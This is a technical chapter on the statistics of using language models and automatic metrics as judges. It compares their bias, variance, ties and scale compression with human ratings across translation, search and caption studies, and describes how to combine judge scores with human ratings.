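The target in these comparisons is the average score that people would give if an evaluator could collect unlimited ratings. By this standard, a panel of the right people has random error but no bias, whereas a judge usually has both. The average squared error of a judge's estimated gap is:

bias² + variance ÷ items

Bias is the difference between the judge's gap over unlimited items and the true human gap. Variance is how much the judge's gap varies from item to item. Adding items reduces only the error from variance.

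Suppose people would score system A 2 points above system B on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of 30 points across items. Suppose also that for two automated judges, the standard deviation is only 10 points. The first judge's gap is biased by −1 point, so it scores A 1 point above B on average. The second's is biased by −3 points, so it scores B 1 point above A on average.

| Items | Panel finds A significantly better | First judge finds A significantly better | Second judge finds B significantly better |
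|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 400 | 27% | 52% | 52% |
| 900 | 52% | 85% | 85% |

The first judge is more likely than the panel to find the real difference, and the second is just as likely to report the opposite. Their standard errors and p-values don't show which judge is which. Increasing the number of items from 100 to 900 reduces the panel's typical error from 3.0 points to 1.0, but the second judge's only from 3.2 to 3.0.

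Han and Kim measured biases of this kind in their chatbot contests. They scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then compared each judge's average scores with the voters'. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than voters did. If that average held for every pair, an Anthropic system that won 40% of the votes would get about 64% from Luna. This wrong result would be about 1.5 standard errors from a tie with 25 verdicts, which is not significant, but about three standard errors away with 100 verdicts, which is. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so a different setting might have reduced the bias.

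A second judge can expose the first judge's bias only if it doesn't share that bias. Seven of Luna's 14 conclusions were right. When Han and Kim accepted only those that Claude Haiku 4.5 also reached, eight remained, and seven of them were right. But Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which come from different companies, reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong.

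### Older evidence from translation metrics

Researchers in machine translation described this problem before language models became common judges. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) examines how often people and metrics pick the wrong system of a pair, and why, using 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2019.

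They repeatedly resampled the human ratings and metric scores and split each error rate into three parts. Bias is the share of pairs on which a metric would still pick the wrong system with unlimited text to score. Variance is the error added by a limited test set. Noise is the error that appears because the human verdicts used as the standard are sometimes wrong. The next table gives these parts in percentage points. The metric BERTScore uses a language model to compare a translation's words with those of a correct translation.

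| Rater | Observed error | Bias | Variance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation | 6.5 | 0 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| BERTScore | 10.2 | 8.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| BLEU | 14.1 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Human ratings have zero bias by assumption, because Wei and Jia defined true quality as the average of an unlimited number of human ratings. They note that professional linguists and crowdworkers can score translations differently, so a panel from one group might be biased when measured against the other's standard.

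For both metrics, most of the error is bias, so a larger test set would barely help. A biased metric can still be more accurate than a small panel of human raters if its variance is low. On average, BERTScore picked the better system about as often as 600 human ratings per system would. On a second dataset, which covered 17 summarisation systems, no metric came close to expert raters. The best, ROUGE, had an error of 29.6%, nearly all of it bias.

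BERTScore also found significant differences on more than half of the translation pairs that people could not separate. Wei and Jia see this as useful for comparing very similar systems, where a metric may be the only evidence. People can rarely check such findings, because even raters who always gave a sentence its true score would need at least 10,000 ratings to reliably detect a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale. In 2019, the top five Chinese-to-English systems were within 3 points of each other.

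At Microsoft, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used far more data in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, comparing metrics with 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 translation systems. For each of 3,344 pairs of systems, they tested the human ratings and the metric scores separately for a significant difference. Among the pairs with no significant difference on COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, 17.3% were false ties, compared with 27.4% for BLEU.

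These percentages also allow a calculation of how many differences each metric found that people did not.

| | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant difference (people: 1,717) | about 2,170 | about 1,960 |
| False ties | 204 | 378 |
| False differentiations | about 650 | about 630 |
| Significant human results in which the metric scored the worse system higher | 60 | 203 |

(The last row includes pairs in which the metric's own difference was not significant, so some of these pairs also count as false ties.)

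Both metrics separated more pairs than people did, with similar numbers of false differentiations, but COMET's extra findings are much more credible. The published accuracy figures imply that COMET ranked the system with the higher human average first in between 84% and 93% of its false differentiations. For BLEU, the range is 48% to 80%, so its extra findings might have been little better than guesses. The human averages for these pairs are themselves uncertain, so some of the disagreements may be the panel's mistakes. Wei and Jia report that most metrics in WMT's 2020 competition contradicted the human verdict on one pair of systems, and that a second round of human evaluation supported the metrics.

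The metrics may also have separated more pairs because they scored more text. Annotators rated about 500 sentences per comparison, drawn from test sets that averaged about 1,000. Kocmi and colleagues also used different significance tests for people and metrics, and warn that such tests differ in power.

People sometimes preferred the system with the lower BLEU score even when the difference was one or two points, which researchers had long regarded as reliable. In the 203 pairs where this preference was significant, the median difference was 1.3 points.

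A biased metric can also distort the data that evaluators later use to validate it. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions of their systems to send for human evaluation. On pairs of their own systems with a significant human difference, BLEU agreed with people 99.4% of the time, more than any other metric. When they compared their systems with other companies', BLEU's agreement fell to 90.7%, while COMET's stayed at about 98%. Versions that people would have liked but BLEU scored poorly had probably never reached the raters. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the versions selected using BLEU may instead have been easy for every metric to rank.

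### Search systems and relevance labels

In search evaluation, a rater usually labels how relevant each document is to a query, and a formula turns the labels into a score for each search system. A biased rater can therefore create differences between the systems' scores without comparing the systems directly.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested this with five years of data from the Deep Learning Track, a competition for search systems. For each year, human assessors had labelled documents for 43 to 82 queries, and GPT-4 had labelled documents for 146 to 618 other queries. Otero and colleagues tested every pair of systems for a significant difference at the 5% level, once with each set of labels.

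GPT-4's labels produced a significant difference on 54% to 94% of the pairs that the human labels left tied, depending on the year and the scoring formula. Otero and colleagues suspected that this was partly because GPT-4 had labeled more queries, so they drew 200 random samples of its queries, each as large as the human set, and averaged the results. The table shows these averages for NDCG, a formula that gives most weight to search results near the top of the list.

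| Year | Human queries | GPT-4 queries | False differentiations, all queries | False differentiations, matched | False ties, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 43 | 157 | 67% | 42% | 17% |
| 2020 | 54 | 146 | 54% | 37% | 6% |
| 2021 | 53 | 424 | 72% | 36% | 9% |
| 2022 | 76 | 424 | 74% | 45% | 8% |
| 2023 | 82 | 618 | 94% | 67% | 7% |

(False differentiations are a share of the pairs that the human labels left tied. False ties are a share of the pairs that the human labels separated.)

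Matching the number of queries eliminated a quarter to a half of the false differentiations. Otero and colleagues consider the remaining rates concerning and conclude that language models cannot yet replace human assessors. But they had no second set of human labels to compare with. Pinson's averages for video laboratories imply that when one laboratory finds no significant difference between two clips, another finds one about a third of the time. Disagreement should be higher between the people and GPT-4, because they labelled different queries, whereas the laboratories rated the same clips. The matched rates of 36% to 45% for 2019 to 2022 may therefore be close to what a second group of assessors would produce, though the 67% in 2023 is harder to explain this way.

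The false-tie rates have a different weakness. Otero and colleagues counted a success whenever both sets of labels gave a significant difference, even if the two differences pointed in opposite directions, so some of the successes could be false rankings.

Other results from the study do suggest bias. Some systems moved more than 40 places in the ranking when GPT-4's labels replaced the human ones. The missed differences also seemed to involve the same few systems, which random error would not explain.

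Language models don't always separate more systems than people do. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), GPT-3.5's labels separated 65% of the system pairs from the 2021 competition by mean average precision, while human labels separated 72%. By NDCG, the figures were 69% and 74%. The cause could be noisy labels or lenient ones, which *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* warns can hide small differences between systems.

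### Exaggerated gaps and separability

A judge can agree with people about which system is better but exaggerate the difference. The judge in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked listings much as the one human rater did, but the gap it found in overall usefulness was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. Haiku and the rater also scored the code on three narrower questions, and the amount of exaggeration varied greatly from question to question.

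| Question | Human gap | Judge's gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of names | 2.55 | 3.55 | 1.4 |
| Clarity of structure | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Usefulness of comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 2.8 |

The ratio for overall usefulness is the largest of the four.

The study had only one human rater, so it shows very little about how far Haiku differs from people in general. Haiku's overall gap was larger than the person's in 17 of the 20 pairs, which would be unlikely if neither rater tended to give larger gaps (p is about 0.003). This is good evidence that Haiku differs from this particular person, but one person's ratings can't show how much people differ from each other. If people's average gaps varied with a standard deviation of just 1.2 points, the 95% interval for people in general would run from about −1.1 to 3.6, which includes Haiku's 3.45.

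The human rater was a volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering, so an expert might have found the raw listings more or less usable. The volunteer was also inconsistent. On four pairs rated twice, the second ratings differed from the first by an average of 0.94 points. The volunteer's overall ratings differed from Haiku's by an average of 1.20 points, only slightly more. Determining whether Haiku exaggerates the differences would require several experienced raters.

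A judge that picks winners can exaggerate differences in a similar way. JuStRank, a 2025 benchmark of judges by Gera and colleagues, calls a judge decisive if its win rates are more extreme than people's. For example, people might prefer one chatbot in 60% of contests, while a decisive judge prefers it in 70%. With 40 contests, 60% is not significantly different from an even split, but 70% is. Decisiveness can be helpful if it arises because the judge is more consistent than individual voters. But it can mislead anyone who needs to know how much better a system is, or who treats the extra significant results as proof of accuracy.

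The same caution applies to benchmarks promoted for their separability, such as the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. Separability is the share of system pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally wide 95% intervals, this requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which is stricter than an ordinary significance test. But separability measures only how consistently a benchmark distinguishes systems, whatever the reason. A program that scored answers by length alone would have high separability if some chatbots always wrote longer answers than others.

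High separability is not a bad sign, however. Among Han and Kim's judges, those that separated the most pairs were also right most often about the pairs they separated. But only a comparison with human votes showed that half of Luna's significant results were wrong. A benchmark should therefore report both separability and how often its significant results match people's.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

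Simple pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs for which human ratings and a metric's scores rank the same system higher. It ignores how certain either ranking is. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which takes this certainty into account. WMT adopted it in 2024 for judging metrics.

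For each pair of systems, A and B, the evaluator calculates one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. Both are one-tailed, so the direction matters. A value near 0 means that A is clearly better, 0.5 means a tie, and a value near 1 means that B is clearly better. Thompson and colleagues obtain them with a paired permutation test that uses 1,000 random permutations. The score for the pair is:

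1 − |human p − metric p|

Soft pairwise accuracy scores a metric on each pair of systems and averages the scores. If people are certain that A is better, the metric scores 1 if it favours A with equal certainty, 0.5 if it shows an exact tie, and 0 if it favours B with certainty. If people find an exact tie, a metric that favours either system with certainty also scores 0.5. The measure therefore penalises false ties and false differentiations equally, and false rankings up to twice as much.

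Two pairs from the caption experiment show how this works. The p-values here come from the published gaps and standard errors. A value near 0 means clothing-type errors clearly scored higher than age errors.

| Judge and condition | Decision | Students' p | Judge's p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, text | false tie | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, image | false differentiation | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

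Doubao loses little because its gap was in the right direction and fairly close to significance. GPT-4o loses more because it reported a difference with certainty when the students provided almost no evidence of one.

Over all six pairs in the text condition, Doubao averages 0.95 and GPT-4o 0.89. GPT-4o ranked higher in the earlier count, with five correct decisions to Doubao's three. Doubao's three false ties all leaned the same way as the students' ratings and lowered its average only slightly. GPT-4o's one false tie, on colour and age errors, leaned the opposite way and scored only 0.34. Soft pairwise accuracy is better for identifying near misses, but a developer who needs a significant result before acting may still prefer the count of correct decisions.

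The measure still depends on sample size because p-values do. If both models had 200 independent scores per error type, with the same means and scatter, Doubao's average in the text condition would rise from 0.95 to almost 1.00. GPT-4o's would fall from 0.89 to 0.85, because it would become more certain of the wrong order for colour and age errors. (Merely rerunning the models on the same captions would create a false version of this effect.)

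The size of the human panel also affects the score. With three students instead of 25 and the same average gaps, the students' p-value for Doubao's pair in the table would be 0.08 instead of 0.00. Doubao's score would rise from 0.83 to 0.91 because a less certain panel is closer to an uncertain judge. For GPT-4o's pair, the smaller panel's result would be even closer to a tie, and the score would fall from 0.61 to 0.54. An evaluator should therefore compare judges only on the same items, with the same number of scores and the same panel.

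Thompson and colleagues tested soft pairwise accuracy on six sets of translations from WMT's 2022 and 2023 competitions. In one set, simple pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while the soft version gave each metric its own. The soft version also had narrower confidence intervals and found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. Thompson and colleagues conclude that it is "more discriminative, and therefore more useful". But a way of scoring metrics can be consistently wrong, so finding more differences doesn't by itself make it better. The stronger argument for soft pairwise accuracy is that it rewards a metric when its scores leave a comparison uncertain and human ratings do too, which simple accuracy cannot do.

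## What to do with a judge that is too coarse

A judge can miss differences that people see if it uses a compressed scale, gives different items the same score, or gives scores that vary too much from run to run. An evaluator should find out which of these is the cause before changing anything, since a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A judge that weighs errors differently from people, as GPT-4o seems to do with colour and age errors, has a separate problem that a finer scale would not fix.

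### Finding the cause

The scores themselves usually contain enough evidence, provided the evaluator has run the judge at least twice on each item.

| Cause | Distribution of scores | On a second run | Items that people separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed scale | Many values in a narrow band | Scores barely change | Get slightly different scores |
| Lost information | A few values, each shared by many items | The same ties return | Get identical scores |
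| Noise | Wide overlap between categories | Scores move up and down | Differ only on average |

*MAGIC* (2025) found that when Google's Gemma 3 12B graded essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, its scores stayed close to the mean, while human graders used the full range. A narrow range doesn't show whether the scores still distinguish better essays from worse ones, because random scores near the average would look the same. The standardised gap is more informative. If it is as large as the human panel's, the narrow range is harmless for significance tests.

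Ties are easier to recognise. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether the answer GPT-4 preferred got the higher score. The paper reports one agreement rate that counts ties as failures and another that counts them as successes, so the difference between the two is the share of ties.

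| Judge | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |

When Llama gave two answers different scores, it usually agreed with GPT-4, so a method that breaks its ties could recover useful distinctions. InternLM did little better than chance on the pairs it separated, so breaking its ties would probably add mostly errors.

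The same study measured noise by collecting ten ratings of each answer. Even for the most stable judges, only 70 to 80% of ratings matched the judge's own most frequent rating.

Rescaling the scores afterwards fixes none of these problems. Multiplying every score by two doubles both the gaps and the standard errors, so every p-value stays the same. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes a similar point about picking the best of several answers. A recalibration that preserves order can bring scores closer to the true level of quality, but it can't change which answer is picked unless scores were already tied. Adding other information about the answers broke ties and improved the final choices, but it lowered agreement about which of two answers was better.

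### Judges that rarely give top marks

Some judges hardly use the upper part of the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared automated judges with human raters on seven sets of items with graded criteria. One set, ELLIPSE, contains essays by English learners, scored on five levels. Human raters put 36.3% of their judgements at level 4 or 5. Three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each put at most 4.2% there. So did Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On six of the seven sets, all four judges gave lower scores on average than people did.

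A judge that avoids the top two levels has only three left, so it will often tie a good essay with an excellent one. But the size of the effect on ELLIPSE is uncertain, because nearly half the human labels fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. Another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, scored an average of 0.46 levels below the rounded labels but only 0.23 below the raw human averages.

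Rao and Callison-Burch list a reluctance to award top levels as one of several possible causes. The judges may also have read the criteria too literally, or lacked conventions that the human raters had learned. Giving the judges a sample essay for each level would help test this, but nobody in the study tried it. Neither higher reasoning effort nor a more expensive model from the same company removed the shortfall.

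Other judges show the opposite pattern. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found scores inflated and crowded near the top of the scale. An evaluator therefore has to look at the scores the chosen judge gives on the task at hand.

### Changing the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. It measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other.

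| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The scale from 0 to 5 had the highest agreement with people overall and on four of the six kinds of item. But its lead over 0 to 100 is small, and each kind had only 25 items. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so 0 to 5 was no coarser than the others. The results therefore compare ranges of numbers and don't show how many levels a judge should have. Agreement can also improve without the judge separating any more categories.

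The numbers on a scale matter even when the number of steps stays the same. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had small Llama and Qwen models rate summaries on a five-step scale labelled 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7, and the labels affected how well the models' scores tracked human ratings. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that shifted and narrow ranges often changed scores the most. Larger and stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the range and better at distinguishing quality, so a stronger model may help more than a new scale.

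*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best scoring range varied between judges and between datasets. A scale from 0 to 5 that allows fractions is a reasonable default, and a pilot can compare it with one or two alternatives.

### Using the probabilities behind the score

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each number on the scale. Normally the evaluator sees only the number that the model writes. Suppose a judge gives one caption a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3, and another caption a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 3.6 and 4.4.

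*TrustJudge* (2025) explains the loss formally. Many different score distributions share the same most likely score, but most of them have different weighted averages. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), methods with continuous scores outperformed those with discrete scores, and taking the most likely score produced the most ties. The benefit was smaller when the judge reasoned before scoring, because reasoning often left nearly all the probability on one number. Liu and colleagues also found that the weighted average usually worked better than the most likely score.

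The decision models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study give more mixed evidence. On four of the seven sets, asking Jev for an average level and rounding it to the nearest whole level matched human labels significantly more often than taking its most likely answer. It matched significantly less often on none. For the Decider, the average was significantly better on two sets and worse on two. The two formats also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could decline to answer.

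Continuous scores almost never tie, so fewer ties are not evidence that the judge has improved. The evaluator has to check whether the new distinctions match the ones people make.

This method requires access to the model's probabilities. An evaluator without that access can run the judge several times at a temperature above zero and average the scores. In the example above, ten runs would estimate each caption's average with a standard error of about 0.15. Averaging therefore reduces both ties and noise, but, as explained earlier, it can't replace testing more items.

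### Asking for a direct comparison

An evaluator can also show the judge two outputs and ask which is better. A judge that would give both a 4 may still identify the worse one. Anand compared this approach with scoring one answer at a time. With single scores, adding questions could not raise reliability above a ceiling between 0.600 and 0.798. For direct comparisons, the lower bounds of the two estimates were higher, at 0.934 and 0.824.

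Li models the effect of showing each pair in both orders, assuming that every verdict has the same independent chance of being wrong. With an error rate of 10%, both verdicts are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. They contradict each other in the remaining 18% of cases, which the evaluator can count as ties. Using both orders therefore turns most wrong verdicts into ties, along with some right ones.

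Direct comparisons require many more requests as the number of items grows. Four captions of one photograph need only four scores, but comparing all six pairs in both orders takes 12 requests. More comparisons also create more chances for error. In Li's model, with a 10% error rate, the best of four texts wins all its comparisons in both orders 53% of the time, while the best of ten does so only 15% of the time.

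Direct comparisons can also make some biases worse. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that they were more vulnerable than absolute scores to features that the judge favors but that have nothing to do with quality. Systems could exploit such features to win comparisons with worse answers. Direct comparison suits minimal pairs best, because two captions that differ by one character have few irrelevant differences. It is riskier for long answers from different systems. It also doesn't measure how severe an error is.

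### Rubrics, references and additional judges

A rubric written for the task can help considerably. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with the instructions for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the reliability ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. Anand concludes that the design of the scoring procedure matters more than the number of judges.

Reference texts, such as a correct translation, give less consistent results. For several translation metrics that have versions with and without a reference, Gao and colleagues published figures on how much human rating each version could save when combined with human raters, using a method described below.

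| Test set | Metric | With reference | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | XCOMET | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | MetricX-23 | 6.1% | 6.6% |

On the English–Chinese set, the best metric used no reference. Results were also mixed in the caption experiment, where replacing the photograph with the correct caption helped Doubao separate errors but did not help GPT-4o. Poor references may explain some of these cases, because a judge that relies on a reference will penalise good outputs that differ from it.

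Additional judges often make the same mistakes as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the three language models repeated 96.0% of the errors that Jev made with most confidence on the graded criteria, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges' errors were independent. No panel of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member. Liu and colleagues had somewhat better results with a program that learns how much weight to give each judge on each item. Its rank correlation with human scores was higher than that of the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 combinations of judges and datasets, and 0.039 higher on average across all 16.

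### Testing the repaired judge on new items

A scale with more points does not necessarily make a judge's ratings finer. A judge that moves from a five-point scale to a 100-point one may use only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which gives the same resolution as before. It may also use all the numbers but assign 71 or 74 almost at random. Exact ties then disappear, but the standardised gaps between categories stay as small as they were.

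Trying several remedies also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries three scales with three prompts each and keeps whichever version separates a particular pair of categories. If the judge can't tell the categories apart and the nine results are independent, at least one will be significant at the 5% level 37% of the time. Results on the same items will be correlated, which lowers the figure but doesn't eliminate the problem.

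The evaluator should choose a remedy using one set of items and repeat the full test on another. For captions, the second set needs new photographs, because writing new errors into captions for the old ones would reuse the same scenes. The new test should use the planned number of items and runs, and count false differentiations and false rankings as well as false ties.

### Combining the judge with human ratings

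A judge that remains too coarse or biased to use alone can still reduce the number of human ratings needed. Gao and colleagues adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. People rate a random sample of the items, and the judge scores those items and many more. For two systems, or two kinds of error, the estimated difference is:

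human gap on rated items + λ × (judge's gap on other items − judge's gap on rated items)

Each gap is an average over items, and the weight λ determines how much the judge's scores count. If λ is 0, the result is the ordinary human estimate.

Suppose people rate colour and age errors in 100 photographs and score age errors 10 points higher than colour errors. The judge scores age errors 3 points higher in the same photographs and 2 points higher in 1,000 others, which suggests that the first 100 happened to have larger gaps than usual. If λ is 4, the combined estimate of the gap is 10 + 4 × (2 − 3), or 6 points.

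The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however biased the judge is. People rate a random sample, so the judge's expected gap is the same in the rated photographs as in the others. Any bias affects both groups equally and cancels out, so the correction is zero on average. The bias would not cancel out if people rated only the photographs that were difficult for the judge, because the two groups would no longer be comparable.

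The best λ gives the smallest variance:

λ = covariance of human and judge's gaps ÷ [(1 + rated items ÷ other items) × variance of judge's gaps]

In the example, the ratio of rated to other items is 0.1. If human gaps rise by 4.4 points on average for each one-point rise in the judge's gaps, λ is 4.4/(1 + 0.1), or 4. In practice the evaluator estimates λ from the rated items, which makes the guarantees approximate in small samples.

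Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations in which people had rated every segment. They hid most of the ratings and tried to recover the full result. One of the automated raters was GEMBA, which prompts a language model to judge translations. The 95% confidence intervals based on GEMBA alone were very narrow and contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

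### How many human ratings this saves

When unrated items far outnumber rated ones, the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the human gaps and the judge's gaps. With a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is 36%, so 256 rated items give the same precision as 400 without the judge. If the judge has only 1,000 other items to score, about 288 rated items are needed.

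A correlation of 0.6 is optimistic. The best metric on each of Gao and colleagues' datasets would reduce the number of items needed by 9% to 19%, averaged over all pairs of systems, so the 400 items would fall to between 326 and 363. GEMBA, which appears in three of the datasets, would reduce the number by 6% to 9%. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should measure the correlation in a pilot instead of assuming it.

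The correlation must be between gaps, not between ordinary scores. Much of the correlation between ordinary scores arises because both raters score easy items higher than hard ones. A gap compares two versions of the same item, so this effect cancels out. On the Czech–Ukrainian translations, the correlation averaged 0.43 for ordinary scores and 0.25 for gaps across metrics and pairs of systems. Squaring 0.43 instead of 0.25 would suggest a saving of about 18% instead of 6%.

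Uniform compression does no harm here. If the judge in the photograph example used half as much of its scale, its gaps would be 1.5 and 1 instead of 3 and 2. The best λ would double to 8, and the estimate would still be 10 + 8 × (1 − 1.5), or 6 points. The correlation and the saving would also stay the same.

Ties reduce the saving, because no λ can restore a distinction that the judge didn't record. Suppose a judge's underlying estimate of each gap correlates with people's at 0.6, but it reports only which caption is better or that they tie. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, we can calculate the loss.

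| What the judge reports | Correlation | Saving | Rated items needed to match 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size of each gap | 0.60 | 36% | 256 |
| Direction only, 40% ties | 0.54 | 29% | 284 |
| Direction only, 80% ties | 0.47 | 22% | 311 |
| Direction only, 95% ties | 0.31 | 10% | 361 |
| Ties only | – | 0% | 400 |

Methods that recover lost information, such as averaging over the judge's probabilities, are worth trying before combining its ratings with human ratings, but stretching its scale is not.

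The choice of significance test matters when people rate few items. In simulations with 20 rated items and no true difference, the standard prediction-powered test gave a significant result up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. After subtracting the judge's average gap, this test randomly flips the signs of the human and judge gaps together and recalculates λ each time.

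The judge that saves the most human ratings may not be the one that agrees best with people on its own. On the Czech–Ukrainian set, MetricX-24 would save the most ratings but ranked eleventh of 25 metrics on soft pairwise accuracy, the agreement measure described earlier. Even a judge whose gaps are consistently opposite to people's can save ratings, because λ becomes negative.

### Choosing how to use the judge

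The results on new items, together with the availability of human raters, determine which of four uses is appropriate.

| Use | When it is justified | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace people | The judge detects the smallest difference that matters and agrees with a human panel about as often as a second panel does, with no sign of systematic bias | Use the judge alone, and repeat the test when the model, prompt or material changes |
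| Screen for large differences | The judge agrees with people on large gaps but not on small ones | Act only on gaps above a tested threshold, and send the others to people |
| Combine | The judge's gaps correlate with human gaps, and people can rate a random sample | Use the prediction-powered estimate |
| Do not use | The judge's gaps are mostly ties or barely correlate with people's, or it is biased and no human ratings are available to correct it | Rely on people |

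The invented judge from the first section shows how sample size affects the choice. With 50 captions per category, the smallest difference it could detect was larger than the gap between its lowest and highest categories, so it would be useless even for screening. With 400 captions, it could detect differences of about 19 human points, so it could screen for large differences but would still often miss the 15-point gaps between neighbouring categories.

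When a judge is used for screening, a result below the threshold means "undecided", not "equal". People should also rate a random sample of the comparisons above the threshold. Otherwise, nobody will notice if the judge keeps rejecting a kind of output that people like, as BLEU may have done at Microsoft.

Combining the judge's scores with human ratings is worthwhile if the human ratings saved would cost more than running the judge. A correlation of 0.2 between gaps saves only 4%, or 16 items out of 400, which may not justify setting up the judge. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16%, or 64 items.

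The caption experiment is too small to show that any of its four models can replace human raters, since each model judged only eight photographs per condition. All four separated gender errors from the other kinds in the text condition, so they might be suitable for screening out gender errors if the result holds on new photographs. GPT-4o should not be used alone to compare colour and age errors. Its average gap between ratings of the two is wrong, but a developer could still combine its ratings with human ones if its gap tends to be larger on the same photographs where people's is larger.
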